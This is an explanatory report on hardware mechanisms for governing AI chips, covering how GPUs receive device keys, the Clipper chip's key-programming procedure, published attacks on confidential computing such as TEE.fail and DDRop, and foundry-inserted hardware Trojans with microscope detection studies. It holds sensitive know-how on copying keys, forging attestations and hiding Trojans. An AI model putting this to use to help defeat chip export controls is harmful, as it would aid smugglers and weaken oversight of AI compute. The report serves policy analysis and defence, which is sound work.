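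The amount of proof needed depends on who has to trust the chips. For an American export rule, Commerce might well accept Nvidia's tests and TSMC's reputation. A rival government would want more before it let such chips into its own data centers. Petrie writes that third parties could trust the off-switches only after a detailed investigation of the design, manufacturing and key loading. Petrie and colleagues expect governments to demand oversight of the plants that make flexHEG's critical parts. Governments would also want monitors at every advanced chip fab, because a country could otherwise escape the limits by making AI chips that lack them.

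## How each chip gets its secret key

All dies of one design are made from the same masks, so they leave the fab with the same circuits, including any root of trust, and with blank fuses. Each GPU gets its own device key later, usually while a packaging and test house is testing the chip. For a feature that relies on identity, such as a location check, the test site may therefore matter more than the fab, because someone who wants to forge a GPU's replies needs a copy of its key and doesn't have to alter its circuits.

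Copying keys can also be much easier than altering circuits. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-center chips, stores a 64-byte secret in each chip, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*. The secrets of 100,000 GPUs would fit in a 6.4-megabyte file. *ZTEE*, by the cryptocurrency research organization Flashbots, estimates that up to ten parties may handle a chip during steps such as packaging and testing. It treats leaked keys and false certificates as more obvious weaknesses than hardware Trojans.

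The H100 gets its key during production, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. That description fits both of the usual ways to load a key, so a regulator would have to ask Nvidia which one it uses.

### Made outside or made inside

| Step | Key made outside the chip | Key made inside the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A computer generates a random private key | A circuit on the chip turns electrical noise into a random number |
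| 2 | The tester, a machine that powers up and checks each chip, writes the key into the fuses | The chip stores the number in its own fuses |
| 3 | The computer works out the matching public key | The chip derives a key pair from the number and sends out only the public key |
| 4 | The designer's certificate authority signs a certificate for the public key | The designer's certificate authority signs a certificate for the public key |
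| 5 | The computer deletes its copy of the private key | There is no outside copy to delete |

When the key comes from outside the chip, it stays secret only if the computer that supplies it deletes its copy. Whoever runs that computer can keep a copy, and so can anyone who taps the tester or the cable between the tester and the computer. Nobody could detect this from the chip or its certificate, because both are genuine. Flashbots rules the method out for this reason.

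Suppose an employee at a test house copied the keys for a month's output and sold the list to a smuggler. The smuggler could then use one computer in Malaysia to make any of those GPUs appear to a location server to be there, without opening any chips. If Nvidia found out, it couldn't replace the keys, because the fuses can be written only once. It could revoke the certificates, but honest owners' GPUs from the same month would also fail the checks.

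The iPhone Wiki's *UID key* records that Apple's processors used to receive their keys from outside the chip, and began generating their own with the generation that includes the A9. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* says key generation now happens entirely inside the Secure Enclave, the chip's isolated security block, so neither Apple nor any supplier can see or store the key. Outsiders mostly have to rely on Apple's account, but if it is true, a designer that doesn't own a fab, like Apple, can keep keys secret from its contractors.

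Apple uses this key mainly to protect data on the device, and nobody elsewhere has to recognize it. A location server does have to recognize a GPU's public key, which makes a new kind of cheating possible. Making keys inside the chip prevents copying, but a dishonest tester could still generate a key pair on a laptop and submit the public half as if it came from a chip. The designer would then issue a genuine certificate to the laptop.

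It also brings back some dependence on the designer and the fab. If someone sabotaged the random-number circuit so that it could produce only a million different keys, anyone who knew how the sabotage worked could compute them all. Flashbots points out that testers can sample the circuit's output and check its distribution. This would catch a crude fault but could miss sabotage that makes predictable numbers look random.

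### How Caliptra protects the loading step

Caliptra started in the Open Compute Project, a group that shares data-center hardware designs, and CHIPS Alliance now hosts its code and documentation. Its guide describes key loading roughly as follows:

1. The tester checks that the new chip works, then switches it into a manufacturing state.
2. The chip makes or receives its seed, the random number from which it derives its key pair.
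3. The chip produces a certificate request, which contains its public key and an authentication code computed with a separate secret.
4. The tester passes the request to a hardware security module, a hardened computer that uses keys without revealing them. The module checks the code and signs the certificate.
5. The tester switches the chip into its production state. Fuses record each change of state, so nobody can return the chip to the manufacturing state and load another seed.

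The authentication code addresses the laptop problem. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that with Caliptra 1.0 alone, an attacker between the chip and the certificate authority could submit their own request and impersonate the chip. Version 2.0 protects the requests. But the code uses the same secret at both ends, so a thief who learned it could again get certificates for chips that don't exist.

Caliptra also accepts seeds from outside, and has some protection if they leak. The chip unscrambles the value in its fuses with another key, which is built into the circuit design and shared by a whole class of chips. A test-house employee who copied only the fuse values could not derive the device keys without this design key, which someone with the layout at the foundry might be able to extract. CHIPS Alliance tells chip companies to consider whether anyone involved in loading seeds could use the design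 key, or could put the same seed in several chips. Chips with the same seed would have the same identity, so a GPU in Malaysia could respond in place of one in China.

The security model of OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, doesn't rely on the foundry or the test house to keep device secrets. Apart from the chip itself, the only equipment trusted with secrets is a machine on the factory floor connected to a security module. But the model does assume that the foundry won't collude with the test house to defeat the check that a chip is genuine. That assumption is reasonable if TSMC prints the dies and Amkor tests them, but if TSMC did both jobs, it would have the access of both the foundry and the test house.

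A draft of Caliptra 2.1 adds a third source for the seed, a mix of the chip's own random number and one from the factory (CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*). If the mixing is sound, neither a sabotaged random-number circuit nor a leaked factory list would by itself reveal the key.

Caliptra also lets a chip's owner add randomness after delivery, which gives the chip a new identity that a thief with the factory seed can't reproduce. This helps a cloud company that fears impostor chips in its own data center, but does little for a regulator who suspects the cloud company. Nvidia could instead add the randomness at its own site after the test house finishes, and use the new identity for location checks. Keys stolen from the test house would then be useless for faking a location, though every GPU would have to make an extra stop.

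### What a designer can control from afar

Nvidia can keep the private key for its root certificate on its own premises and give each test site a separate, subordinate signing key stored in a hardware security module. If a site's key were misused, Nvidia could revoke that site's signing authority without affecting the others.

Such modules are already sold for simpler chips. NXP's *User Guide* describes one on a smart card, which customers use to load software into NXP microcontrollers at factories they don't trust. A 2022 patent, *Securely provisioning a target device*, describes closer supervision. A central authority sends the factory machine instructions and a separate authorization message, and the machine can carry out only what the message permits. Nvidia could use such a message to cap certificates at the number of chips it ordered.

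Comparing records can also reveal extra certificates. Suppose Nvidia orders 10,000 GPUs, the test logs show 9,200 good ones, and the module has issued 9,260 certificates. The 60 extra certificates might belong to chips that failed a later test, to chips that somebody kept, or to no chips at all. Nvidia could revoke these until the test house explained them. A central list of valid public keys would also stop a thief from registering a new key under a real GPU's serial number. But counting can't reveal copied keys, because if someone copied all 9,200, there would still be 9,200 good chips with one certificate each.

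The contractor still has the chips, the tester and the building, and its staff might not follow the agreed method. Estonia required the chips in its national ID cards to generate their own keys, but the manufacturer, Gemalto, had set up its machines to generate keys outside the chips, Postimees reported. Arnis Parsovs of the University of Tartu became suspicious when he found two cards with similar public keys. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* describes how he found this and other flaws by studying certificates from a public repository. If the keys generated outside the chips had shown no pattern, the certificates would not have revealed what Gemalto had done.

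A designer can also send a witness. Apple runs AI tasks for its devices on Private Cloud Compute servers, and it says that an outside observer monitors the checks on these servers before they enter service (Arcium's *Beyond Apple’s Promises*). In the 1990s the US government posted its own witnesses where chips received their keys.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave the government a way to listen. Each chip had an 80-bit secret called a unit key. Anyone with the unit key could recover the encryption key for any call made with that chip, so the government kept a copy in two parts for authorized wiretaps. A location check needs a key that only the chip has, but Clipper posed a similar practical problem because a contractor had to put a different secret in every chip without learning any of them.

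Some accounts from the time do not clearly distinguish who designed, fabricated, and programmed the Clipper chip. *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), a briefing that the FBI director sent to the White House, describes the chip as produced by Mykotronx, a small company in Torrance, California. *Clipper Chip Technology*, a fact sheet dated April 30, 1993, lists the roles separately: the National Security Agency (NSA) specified the functions, Mykotronx designed the logic, VLSI fabricated the chip, and Mykotronx programmed it.

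*Key Escrowing Today* (1994), by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, confirms that VLSI Technology manufactured the first chips and Mykotronx programmed them. Denning had reviewed the system as an outside expert, and Smid managed the program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The paper names NIST and a division of the Treasury Department as the escrow agents, which each held one part of every unit key.

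The chips left VLSI's fab without keys. Programming added a serial number, the unit key, a family key common to all the chips, and control software. It raised the price of a chip from $16 to $26.

Mykotronx did the programming in a vault-like room on its own premises. By 1994 a session went like this:

1. Each escrow agent generated a random seed at its own office, and its officers carried the seed to the room in sealed packaging.
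2. A workstation combined the two seeds with whatever the officers typed on the keyboard, and produced a unit key for each chip.
3. The workstation split each unit key into two parts, encrypted them and wrote them to separate floppy disks.
4. A programming machine wrote the unit keys into the chips, at about 120 chips an hour.
5. Each agent's officers took their own set of disks home. Before leaving, the officers erased the key data from the workstation and locked its hard disk in a safe.

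The split used a simple operation called exclusive-or, written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The workstation chose a random part *U*<sub>1</sub> and computed the other part from the unit key *U*:

*U*<sub>2</sub> = *U* ⊕ *U*<sub>1</sub>

Combining the two parts with the same operation gives back *U*. Someone with only one part learns nothing about *U*, because every possible unit key corresponds to some value of the other part.

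At least one officer from each escrow agent had to be in the room during programming. If one of them left, everyone had to leave, and unlocking the door again required both agents. The officers watched the programming, but no one could be both an escrow officer and a chip programmer.

The keyboard input improved on an earlier plan described in *The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993). Under that plan, the unit keys would have depended only on the two seeds and the chips' serial numbers, so anyone who kept both seeds could later have recomputed every key from that session.

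Mykotronx's president, Ted Bettwy, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Code's Security Worries Privacy Watchdogs* (1993) that the company had no access to the keys. But Mykotronx and the NSA had designed the programming machine, and an officer watching it could not see whether it was secretly saving copies of the keys. The company's own security had also failed. Someone had gone through its garbage, reconstructed its records from used typewriter ribbons, and published details including the brand of its office safe and the fact that it had never changed the combination.

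Securing the programming also didn't fix flaws in the chip's design. Matt Blaze showed that someone using a prototype card with a related chip could defeat the wiretap feature in about 42 minutes of automated guessing, without stealing a key. Denning and Smid considered the attack impractical for live phone calls. They describe physical security for the escrow agents' offices, the programming room, the machine that decrypted calls and the chips themselves, but they don't mention VLSI's fab.

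The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994. NIST recorded that 213 individuals, 19 industry organizations and seven federal bodies objected to its proposing the standard without announcing the details of the escrow system. By 1996 the chip was defunct, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. Much of the opposition was to the government having the keys at all. A location check avoids that objection if each GPU makes its own key, because the officials on the test floor would have no keys to collect.

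The procedure would suit AI chips fairly well. One machine working around the clock at Clipper's pace could program about a million chips a year, and an extra $10 would hardly matter on a GPU that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Location would be harder. Mykotronx was in California, but American officials would need permission to be present on a test floor in Taiwan. Once it opens, the packaging and test plant that Amkor is building in Arizona could give them a test floor under American law, even if the dies came from a fab in Taiwan.

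## What the record of commercial security chips shows

Google, Nvidia and AMD all sell or use security hardware that other companies manufacture for them. Customers trust this hardware with secrets, though hardly any of them have inspected a fab. A government might therefore expect that it could order the designer to include a governance feature without also controlling the fab. Whether the comparison holds depends on how these chips have failed and whether any of their owners wanted them to fail.

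### Security hardware from outside factories

Google fits Chromebooks and servers with a small, separate root-of-trust chip. Its own chips of this kind have carried the Titan name, and the newest, OpenTitan, has a largely public design that Google developed with partners including the nonprofit lowRISC. heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025) names the Taiwanese company Nuvoton as the production partner. Google announced in March 2026, in *OpenTitan shipping in production*, that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale and that its data centers would get it later that year. Google says that anyone can review and test the design, and that it runs more than 40,000 automated tests on it a night. It adds that a company wanting "complete end-to-end control of the manufacturing process" could make the chip itself, which implies that buying from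 Nuvoton gives less control.

Nvidia's root of trust is part of the GPU, so TSMC manufactures it with the rest of the chip. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Hopper H100 Tensor Core GPU TSMC Custom NVIDIA 4N FinFET Process* identifies the H100's manufacturing process as a TSMC process customized for Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a Blackwell GPU never exposes its signing key to software, firmware or the host machine. The confidential-computing mode that depends on this key also works on the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, according to its *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*. So some of the chips that most worry export officials already contain the parts a location check needs. Gu and colleagues found that in some machines a separate Microchip controller also checks the GPU's first firmware, so the chain of trust there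 includes another company's chip.

AMD is fabless as well, and TSMC makes most of its recent processors. Each of its EPYC server chips contains a secure processor, a small controller that sets up a protection called SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a rented share of a server that behaves like a separate computer) and is meant to keep a customer's data private even from the company running the server. Intel sells similar protections, SGX and TDX. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer cloud services based on this kind of protection, known as confidential computing, so the customers include companies that would lose a lot if it failed.

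### Flaws that were in the design

Most known failures come from mistakes in the design or firmware, and AMD had several in 2025 and 2026.

Two attacks became public in November 2026. *Mior* (2026) exploits a mistake in how the AMD chip starts up, and needs no tampering with the processor. The attack let researchers at ETH Zurich read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). They could also make a malicious machine's attestation describe a harmless one. AMD listed corrected firmware dated August 12 and planned to give server makers the full update in December. *SKYFALL* leaks data that the processor should have kept private, and the researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key. AMD fixed it in microcode, the low-level code inside the processor.

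Several others came shortly before:

- *Fabricked* (April 2026) also gave a dishonest server operator access to protected memory and false attestation reports, without physical access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.
- *StackWarp* (January 2026) affected five generations of AMD processor, from Zen 1 to Zen 5, according to CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026). It let an attacker interfere with a protected machine without reading its memory.
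- AMD's February 2026 bulletin disclosed that an attacker who already had high privileges could switch on a debugging interface inside the chip. AMD supplied firmware fixes for the bulletin's flaws.
- In February 2025, Google researchers found that AMD processors used a weak method to check signatures on microcode, so an attacker could load microcode that AMD had never approved.

The microcode flaw is the most worrying for a usage limit in firmware, because an owner who found a similar flaw in a GPU could load firmware without the limit.

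Nvidia's public record is shorter. Gu and colleagues reported several weaknesses to the company, including the readable command metadata on the H100, but they did not forge an attestation or extract a device key. The record may be shorter because Nvidia designed its system well, or because fewer people have been able to examine it, since most of the firmware is secret and the feature is only a few years old.

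AMD could make the repairs described here with new firmware or microcode, so TSMC had no part in them. But such updates reach customers slowly. *SoK: SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues) tracked six serious flaws in Intel's SGX across six motherboard makers. The makers took about 52 days after a flaw became public to offer updates for half of their products, and owners often had to install those updates by hand. A cloud company that wants protection will eventually install them, but a smuggler who benefits from the flaw will not. A location server could still refuse replies from chips with outdated firmware.

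A weakness in an attestation protocol can also affect products from many companies. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. The protocol confirms that a machine is running genuine, unmodified software but doesn't confirm where the machine is, so an attacker can redirect the customer's connection to a different machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A timed ping is partly protected against such redirection because the detour would lengthen the reply time.

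### Cheap attacks by whoever holds the machine

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster: TEE.fail*, spied on the connection between a processor and its memory for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment. People had assumed this took expensive laboratory equipment, and one earlier estimate was $170,000. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date, and could then sign false reports as if protected Intel machines had produced them. On an AMD server, they recovered signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine.

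*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a still cheaper attack, which uses a small circuit board built from $159 of parts, not counting the researchers' own work. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs one short visit to install the board. It can interfere with protected machines on both Intel and AMD servers, and on Intel the researchers also used it to forge attestation reports. Earlier active attacks of this kind worked only on an older type of memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

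These flaws are much harder to repair. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. AMD planned no firmware updates for TEE.fail either, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Better memory encryption would require new chips. Starting in December 2025, AMD did release firmware against a different physical attack, which could let an attacker run their own code on the secure processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the firmware as an extra precaution against an attack the product was never meant to stop.

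Intel and AMD do not claim that their products protect against attacks on the memory connection. That is reasonable for most customers, because a large cloud company guards its buildings and would lose its business if caught attacking its own servers. Those safeguards don't protect a governance feature, because the company running the server may be the one trying to cheat.

These attacks place a circuit board between a server's processor and its removable memory modules. A $159 board of this kind cannot reach an H100's main memory, which is inside the package with the GPU die. But Nvidia does not encrypt that memory and relies on the package to keep people out, so anyone who got inside would not have to defeat encryption as well.

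Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's check without opening the package, while running work without protection. They did this by presenting the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. This trick would work less well against a location check, which requires a particular GPU, but it would easily defeat a check that accepted any genuine Nvidia GPU.

Giving each GPU a unique key also limits the damage from extracting one, because a smuggler would need to repeat the work for each GPU. Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its transactions private, instead gave every participating machine the same master secret, protected by Intel's SGX. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted it from one server and could then decrypt the state of the whole network. Chuang and colleagues later did the same with their memory equipment.

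Since TEE.fail, some services have begun to accept protected machines only if they are in a known cloud data center or on a list of processors in safe places. This restores the security guarantee by relying on a trustworthy holder. An export rule can't do the same for a smuggled GPU, because the holder is the person the rule is meant to catch.

### Leaked keys and the missing foundry case

Companies have lost important keys, although none of the attacks above began with a device key that leaked from a factory. In 2022, hackers stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia software. In 2023, thieves who broke into the computer maker MSI published private keys that Intel's Boot Guard relies on to check the first firmware on some MSI machines. Those keys are hard to replace because the matching public information is fixed in fuses.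 Both leaks came from company networks rather than a fab or test floor, so control of the factory would not have prevented them.

The closest case to a key-loading failure is Gemalto's handling of the Estonian identity cards. It became public that Gemalto had broken a rule and that some keys were faulty, but there was no public report of a thief using copied keys.

As for tampering at a foundry, there appears to be no publicly known case involving the security hardware of Google, Nvidia or AMD. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, gives a useful way to see how one-sided the record is. He lists six things that a user of a chip like Intel's has to take on trust:

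1. The design is secure.
2. The factory made the chip according to the design.
3. Nobody learned the chip's root secret during manufacture.
4. Nobody who holds the chip can extract that secret cheaply.
5. Computations do not leak data through side effects such as power use.
6. Nobody can forge an attestation.

Public attacks have undermined the first and last in particular, and Chuang and colleagues cast serious doubt on whether keys are safe from someone who has the machine. The second and third concern the factory, and none of the attacks described above broke either. Bellemare still treats the manufacturer as a possible attacker. He cites an earlier warning that one malicious employee could compromise a component used in many products, and adds that such a person would try to stay hidden.

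Flashbots is more alarmed, arguing that the many known cases of malicious hardware make it likely that more is in use today, undetected. It refers to a recent deadly case, presumably the exploding pagers in Lebanon in September 2024. The danger in those pagers came from explosives, not altered chip circuits. The case is good evidence that a sufficiently motivated state will tamper with a supply chain, but weak evidence about foundries.

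### Intel had its own fabs

Intel is a natural comparison with AMD because it both designed and fabricated the processors with SGX and TDX. If outsourcing production were the main source of trouble, Intel should have had much less trouble than AMD.

*Risk Analysis of Intel SGX and Other TEEs* describes how the Foreshadow attack of 2018 let attackers forge SGX attestations. TDX, Intel's newer system for protecting whole virtual machines, has had serious flaws too. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) reviewed it for Google, with Intel's help, in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*. They found five vulnerabilities, one of which gave a server operator complete control of a protected machine. Intel fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anybody had used them against its customers. Support for moving protected machines between servers and a few other features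 had added almost 35,000 lines of code to TDX, creating many more places for mistakes.

In April, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responded to research showing that a cloud operator could infer private data from patterns of memory use. Intel said software developers could prevent this by following its guidance. On November 10, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) listed another critical flaw. It was in the component that helps move TDX machines and could let an attacker gain privileges by impersonating someone else.

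| Origin of the failure | AMD, using outside foundries | Intel, using its own fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Design or firmware | Mior, Skyfall, Fabricked, StackWarp | Foreshadow, and the five flaws Google found |
| Physical attack by the holder | TEE.fail and DDRop | TEE.fail and DDRop, both with forged attestation |
| Device key leaked in production | No known public case | No known public case |
| Tampering at the fab | No known public case | No known public case |

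Intel's long record in the table partly reflects the large amount of attack research that SGX attracted, so the table should not be read as a score. The companies also made different design choices. When Intel announced that its Xeon 7 would be the last processor with SGX, it attributed the decision to how cloud companies work, and fab ownership had nothing to do with it. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) describes Intel's explanation as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for cloud companies.

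Owning its fabs did not protect Intel from design mistakes or from attacks by people with physical access to its chips, and a government that took over a GPU fab should expect the same. The comparison with AMD can't show whether ownership prevents tampering during manufacture, because neither company has a known case. Ownership may have protected Intel while AMD was lucky, or nobody may have tried to tamper with either company's chips.

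### How much an empty record proves

The value of an empty record depends on how likely a case would have been to come to light. Suppose somebody starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a foundry has altered at least one commercial security chip. If tampering would become public 90% of the time, hearing of no case should reduce that estimate to about 1%:

0.10 × 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 0.011

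But if tampering would become public only 5% of the time, the estimate barely moves, from 10% to about 9.5%:

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.095

The figures are invented, but the second case is probably closer to reality because so few people inspect the chips. OpenTitan is one chip that did get a close examination, by the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes how its staff etched and milled production chips open, then tested whether an attacker could extract keys or disrupt the security logic with lasers. The work led to several improvements, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. This is far more scrutiny than most chips get, but the tests measured how well the chip resists attack. Comparing every circuit with the intended layout is a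 separate and much larger job.

To make that comparison, an outsider would need a record of the chip's intended design. Flashbots explains that OpenTitan publishes its circuit description but not its final layout, partly because foundries keep the details of their processes secret. The public has neither for an Nvidia GPU. TechInsights sells an analysis of the H100's floorplan, which can show where the large blocks are. But without Nvidia's files, nobody could tell whether the foundry had added a small unexplained circuit or Nvidia had ordered it.

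A case of foundry tampering might also be listed in the wrong row of the table, as a design flaw. Security researchers usually study how a finished chip behaves, so if they found a circuit that revealed a key under odd conditions, they would report it to the designer as a flaw, and the designer might release a firmware fix. The designer could check whether the mistake was in its own files, but it might not think to, and announcing that its foundry had tampered with the chip would be embarrassing. The foundry row could therefore stay empty even if a foundry had tampered with a chip, though this is no reason to suspect that AMD's or Intel's known flaws were deliberate.

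### Owners who want the protection to fail

Customers of commercial security chips mostly want the protection to work. A bank that rents a protected machine will install updates, complain about flaws, and switch providers if it is dissatisfied. Researchers who find a flaw tell the manufacturer, often months before they publish. A smuggler with a warehouse of GPUs, by contrast, would keep a useful flaw secret for as long as possible. A governance feature would therefore probably come under serious attack sooner than the commercial record suggests, and the attack would probably take longer to come to light.

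Copy protection is a closer match because the machine's owner is the opponent. PowerDVD, the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC, used Intel's SGX to hide the discs' decryption keys from the computer's owner. Van Schaik and colleagues found that PowerDVD accepted machines with known, unpatched security holes, presumably because refusing them would have shut out many paying customers. They extracted attestation keys from such machines and then recovered the disc keys.

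A regulator could face the same choice with GPUs. After a serious flaw, it could reject replies from every chip that had not yet installed the fix, including thousands in honest data centers that were slow to update. Or it could keep accepting those replies for a few months, during which smugglers could exploit the flaw. Nvidia has some experience defending chips against their owners, since its confidential mode grew out of circuits that stop people from copying films as the GPU plays them.

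OpenTitan is a good commercial product, but it is far from a governance feature. Google advertises "ownership transfer", which gives buyers full control of the chip's updates and confidence that the chip serves their interests. Buyers reasonably want this from a security chip in their own servers, but a location check would be worth very little if the owner fully controlled its updates.

Foundries have already had some reason to tamper with chips, or to let a government do so, because a hidden weakness in a server processor would be valuable to any intelligence service. The lack of a known case is therefore some reassurance. But nobody has yet had a strong reason to corrupt a governance feature at the fab, because no law requires AI chips to have one. If the Chip Security Act passes, China would gain such a reason, though smugglers would probably try cheaper methods first. Falsifying paperwork,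 exploiting a firmware flaw or using a stolen list of keys would all cost less than recruiting someone inside TSMC. Tampering at the fab would become more attractive as designers blocked those methods, and most attractive under an agreement between rival governments that placed real limits on how they could use their own chips.

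## Whether a foundry could tamper with a governance feature unseen

Nobody has publicly caught a foundry tampering with a commercial security chip, but researchers have designed such changes to test whether they could be detected. Their results suggest that a foundry could hide a small change from ordinary tests, and perhaps from an electron microscope. Whether a change to a GPU would go undetected depends mostly on how many chips carry it and on what an inspector can see.

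### What the foundry has and lacks

TSMC receives Nvidia's finished layout and controls the process that turns it into silicon. A foundry typically also offers a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits, such as single logic gates, that fill most of a digital chip, so it knows what each cell does. To make the chip, it doesn't need the readable circuit description, with its named signals, or Nvidia's firmware-signing keys. Without those keys, a foundry couldn't sign a version of the firmware that left out the location check. But it could alter the circuit that checks signatures so that the chip accepted unsigned firmware, and no update could fix that circuit.

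An attacker at the foundry would first have to find the governance circuit among tens of billions of transistors. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) explains that standard software can turn a layout back into a list of gates and connections, though without meaningful names. Simulating the chip then helps show what each part does. A public specification or an accomplice at the chip designer would make the search easier. OpenTitan's public design would therefore help a dishonest foundry as well as honest inspectors, while Nvidia's secrecy about the H100 hinders both.

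The attacker may also not know how the designer will test the finished chips. If the signature check accepted every file, Nvidia would discover the tampering as soon as it tried one with an invalid signature. A careful attacker would therefore design the hardware Trojan to switch on only after an unlikely event, called a trigger.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST white paper (Rekhi, Amberiadis et al., 2025), considers a dishonest designer more dangerous than a dishonest manufacturer. It rates the threat of a Trojan at 10 when the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines the circuit blocks) all conspire. The rating drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These numbers only rank the threats and are based on judgment, not measurement. One reason the paper gives for rating the manufacturer as less dangerous is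 that it has to add extra hardware, which is easier to detect, but some Trojans need no extra hardware.

### Every die or a few wafers

An altered mask puts the same change in every die the foundry prints with it. One person could cause this by editing the layout file before the masks are made, and would not need to do anything else.

Altering only some of the chips takes more effort. The foundry could use a second mask for selected wafers, or treat those wafers with different chemicals. Levine also lists circuit editing, which changes a chip after fabrication, but editing thousands of GPUs would presumably be very slow.

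Changing a few wafers leaves less evidence than changing the mask, but a smuggler who had paid for altered GPUs would need to obtain those particular ones. TSMC has little control over where a chip goes after it leaves the foundry. If the change were in the mask, the smuggler could use any GPU of that model.

### A Trojan with no added parts

During fabrication, the foundry dopes the silicon, implanting small amounts of other elements to set its electrical behavior. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014; first presented in 2013) showed that changing the doping in a few places can fix a gate's output permanently at 1 or 0, without adding any wires or transistors.

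Becker and colleagues tried the idea on a random-number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces its output by encrypting one unpredictable 128-bit number, using another as the key. The Trojan froze the whole key and 96 bits of the other number, leaving only 32 bits unpredictable. The output still looked random, because good encryption scrambles its input thoroughly, and it passed NIST's statistical tests. An attacker could also choose the frozen values so that the generator passed its built-in self-test. But anyone who knew those values would have only 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possibilities to try for each output. The Trojan changed four transistors in each of 224 storage cells, fewer than 900 in all.

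A foundry might use the same method to sabotage the circuit a GPU uses to generate its own device key, unless part of the randomness came from outside the chip.

Becker and colleagues tested their Trojans only in simulation. They believed that microscope inspection would almost certainly miss the changes, since every wire looked right. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues soon showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that this was too pessimistic. They used an electron microscope to tell apart all four combinations of doping in a chip that used the same principle. However, the layer they had to photograph could require up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring.

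### A Trojan in the empty space

Yang and colleagues produced a working 65-nanometer chip containing a Trojan called A2. The Trojan can be as small as one added gate, which fits in the empty space that chip layouts normally contain. Its capacitor gains a little charge each time a chosen wire changes value, and the charge leaks away unless the changes come quickly. When the capacitor is full, the Trojan flips the bit that separates ordinary programs from the operating system.

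The attacker triggers A2 by running a program that makes a particular wire switch unusually fast. A2 worked in all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and took up less than 0.08% of a 2.1 mm² chip. Ordinary benchmark programs did not trigger it. This kind of trigger would suit a smuggler, who could run the program on a GPU after delivery.

A2 doesn't fully show what a foundry could do alone. Yang and colleagues chose an open-source processor and produced its layout themselves, so they knew much more about it than TSMC would know about a GPU. They argue that a foundry could recover enough information from the layout, which is plausible, but they didn't have to work from the layout alone.

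Hou, He and colleagues (2018), in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, proposed building a detector for analog Trojans into the chip. Becker and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker could alter a built-in detector as well.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

In the best public test of microscope inspection, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues split into two teams and used four real chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes. The red team altered the layout files instead of the chips, so that each chip differed from its file in ten places. Four of the differences looked like added cells and six like replaced ones. This is a reasonable substitute for altering the silicon, because the inspectors were only looking for differences between chip and file.

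The blue team removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the photographs with the layout. The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. The software also raised 517 false alarms among about 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of them.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* called for "cautious optimism" and suggested that a clean room, a better microscope and improved software could raise the detection rate. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same photographs to find out whether the images or the cells limited detection. Their software compares the positions of vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. It first builds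 a clean model of each cell type from many copies, so dust on one copy matters less.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added cells found by Puschner and colleagues | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found by Puschner and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
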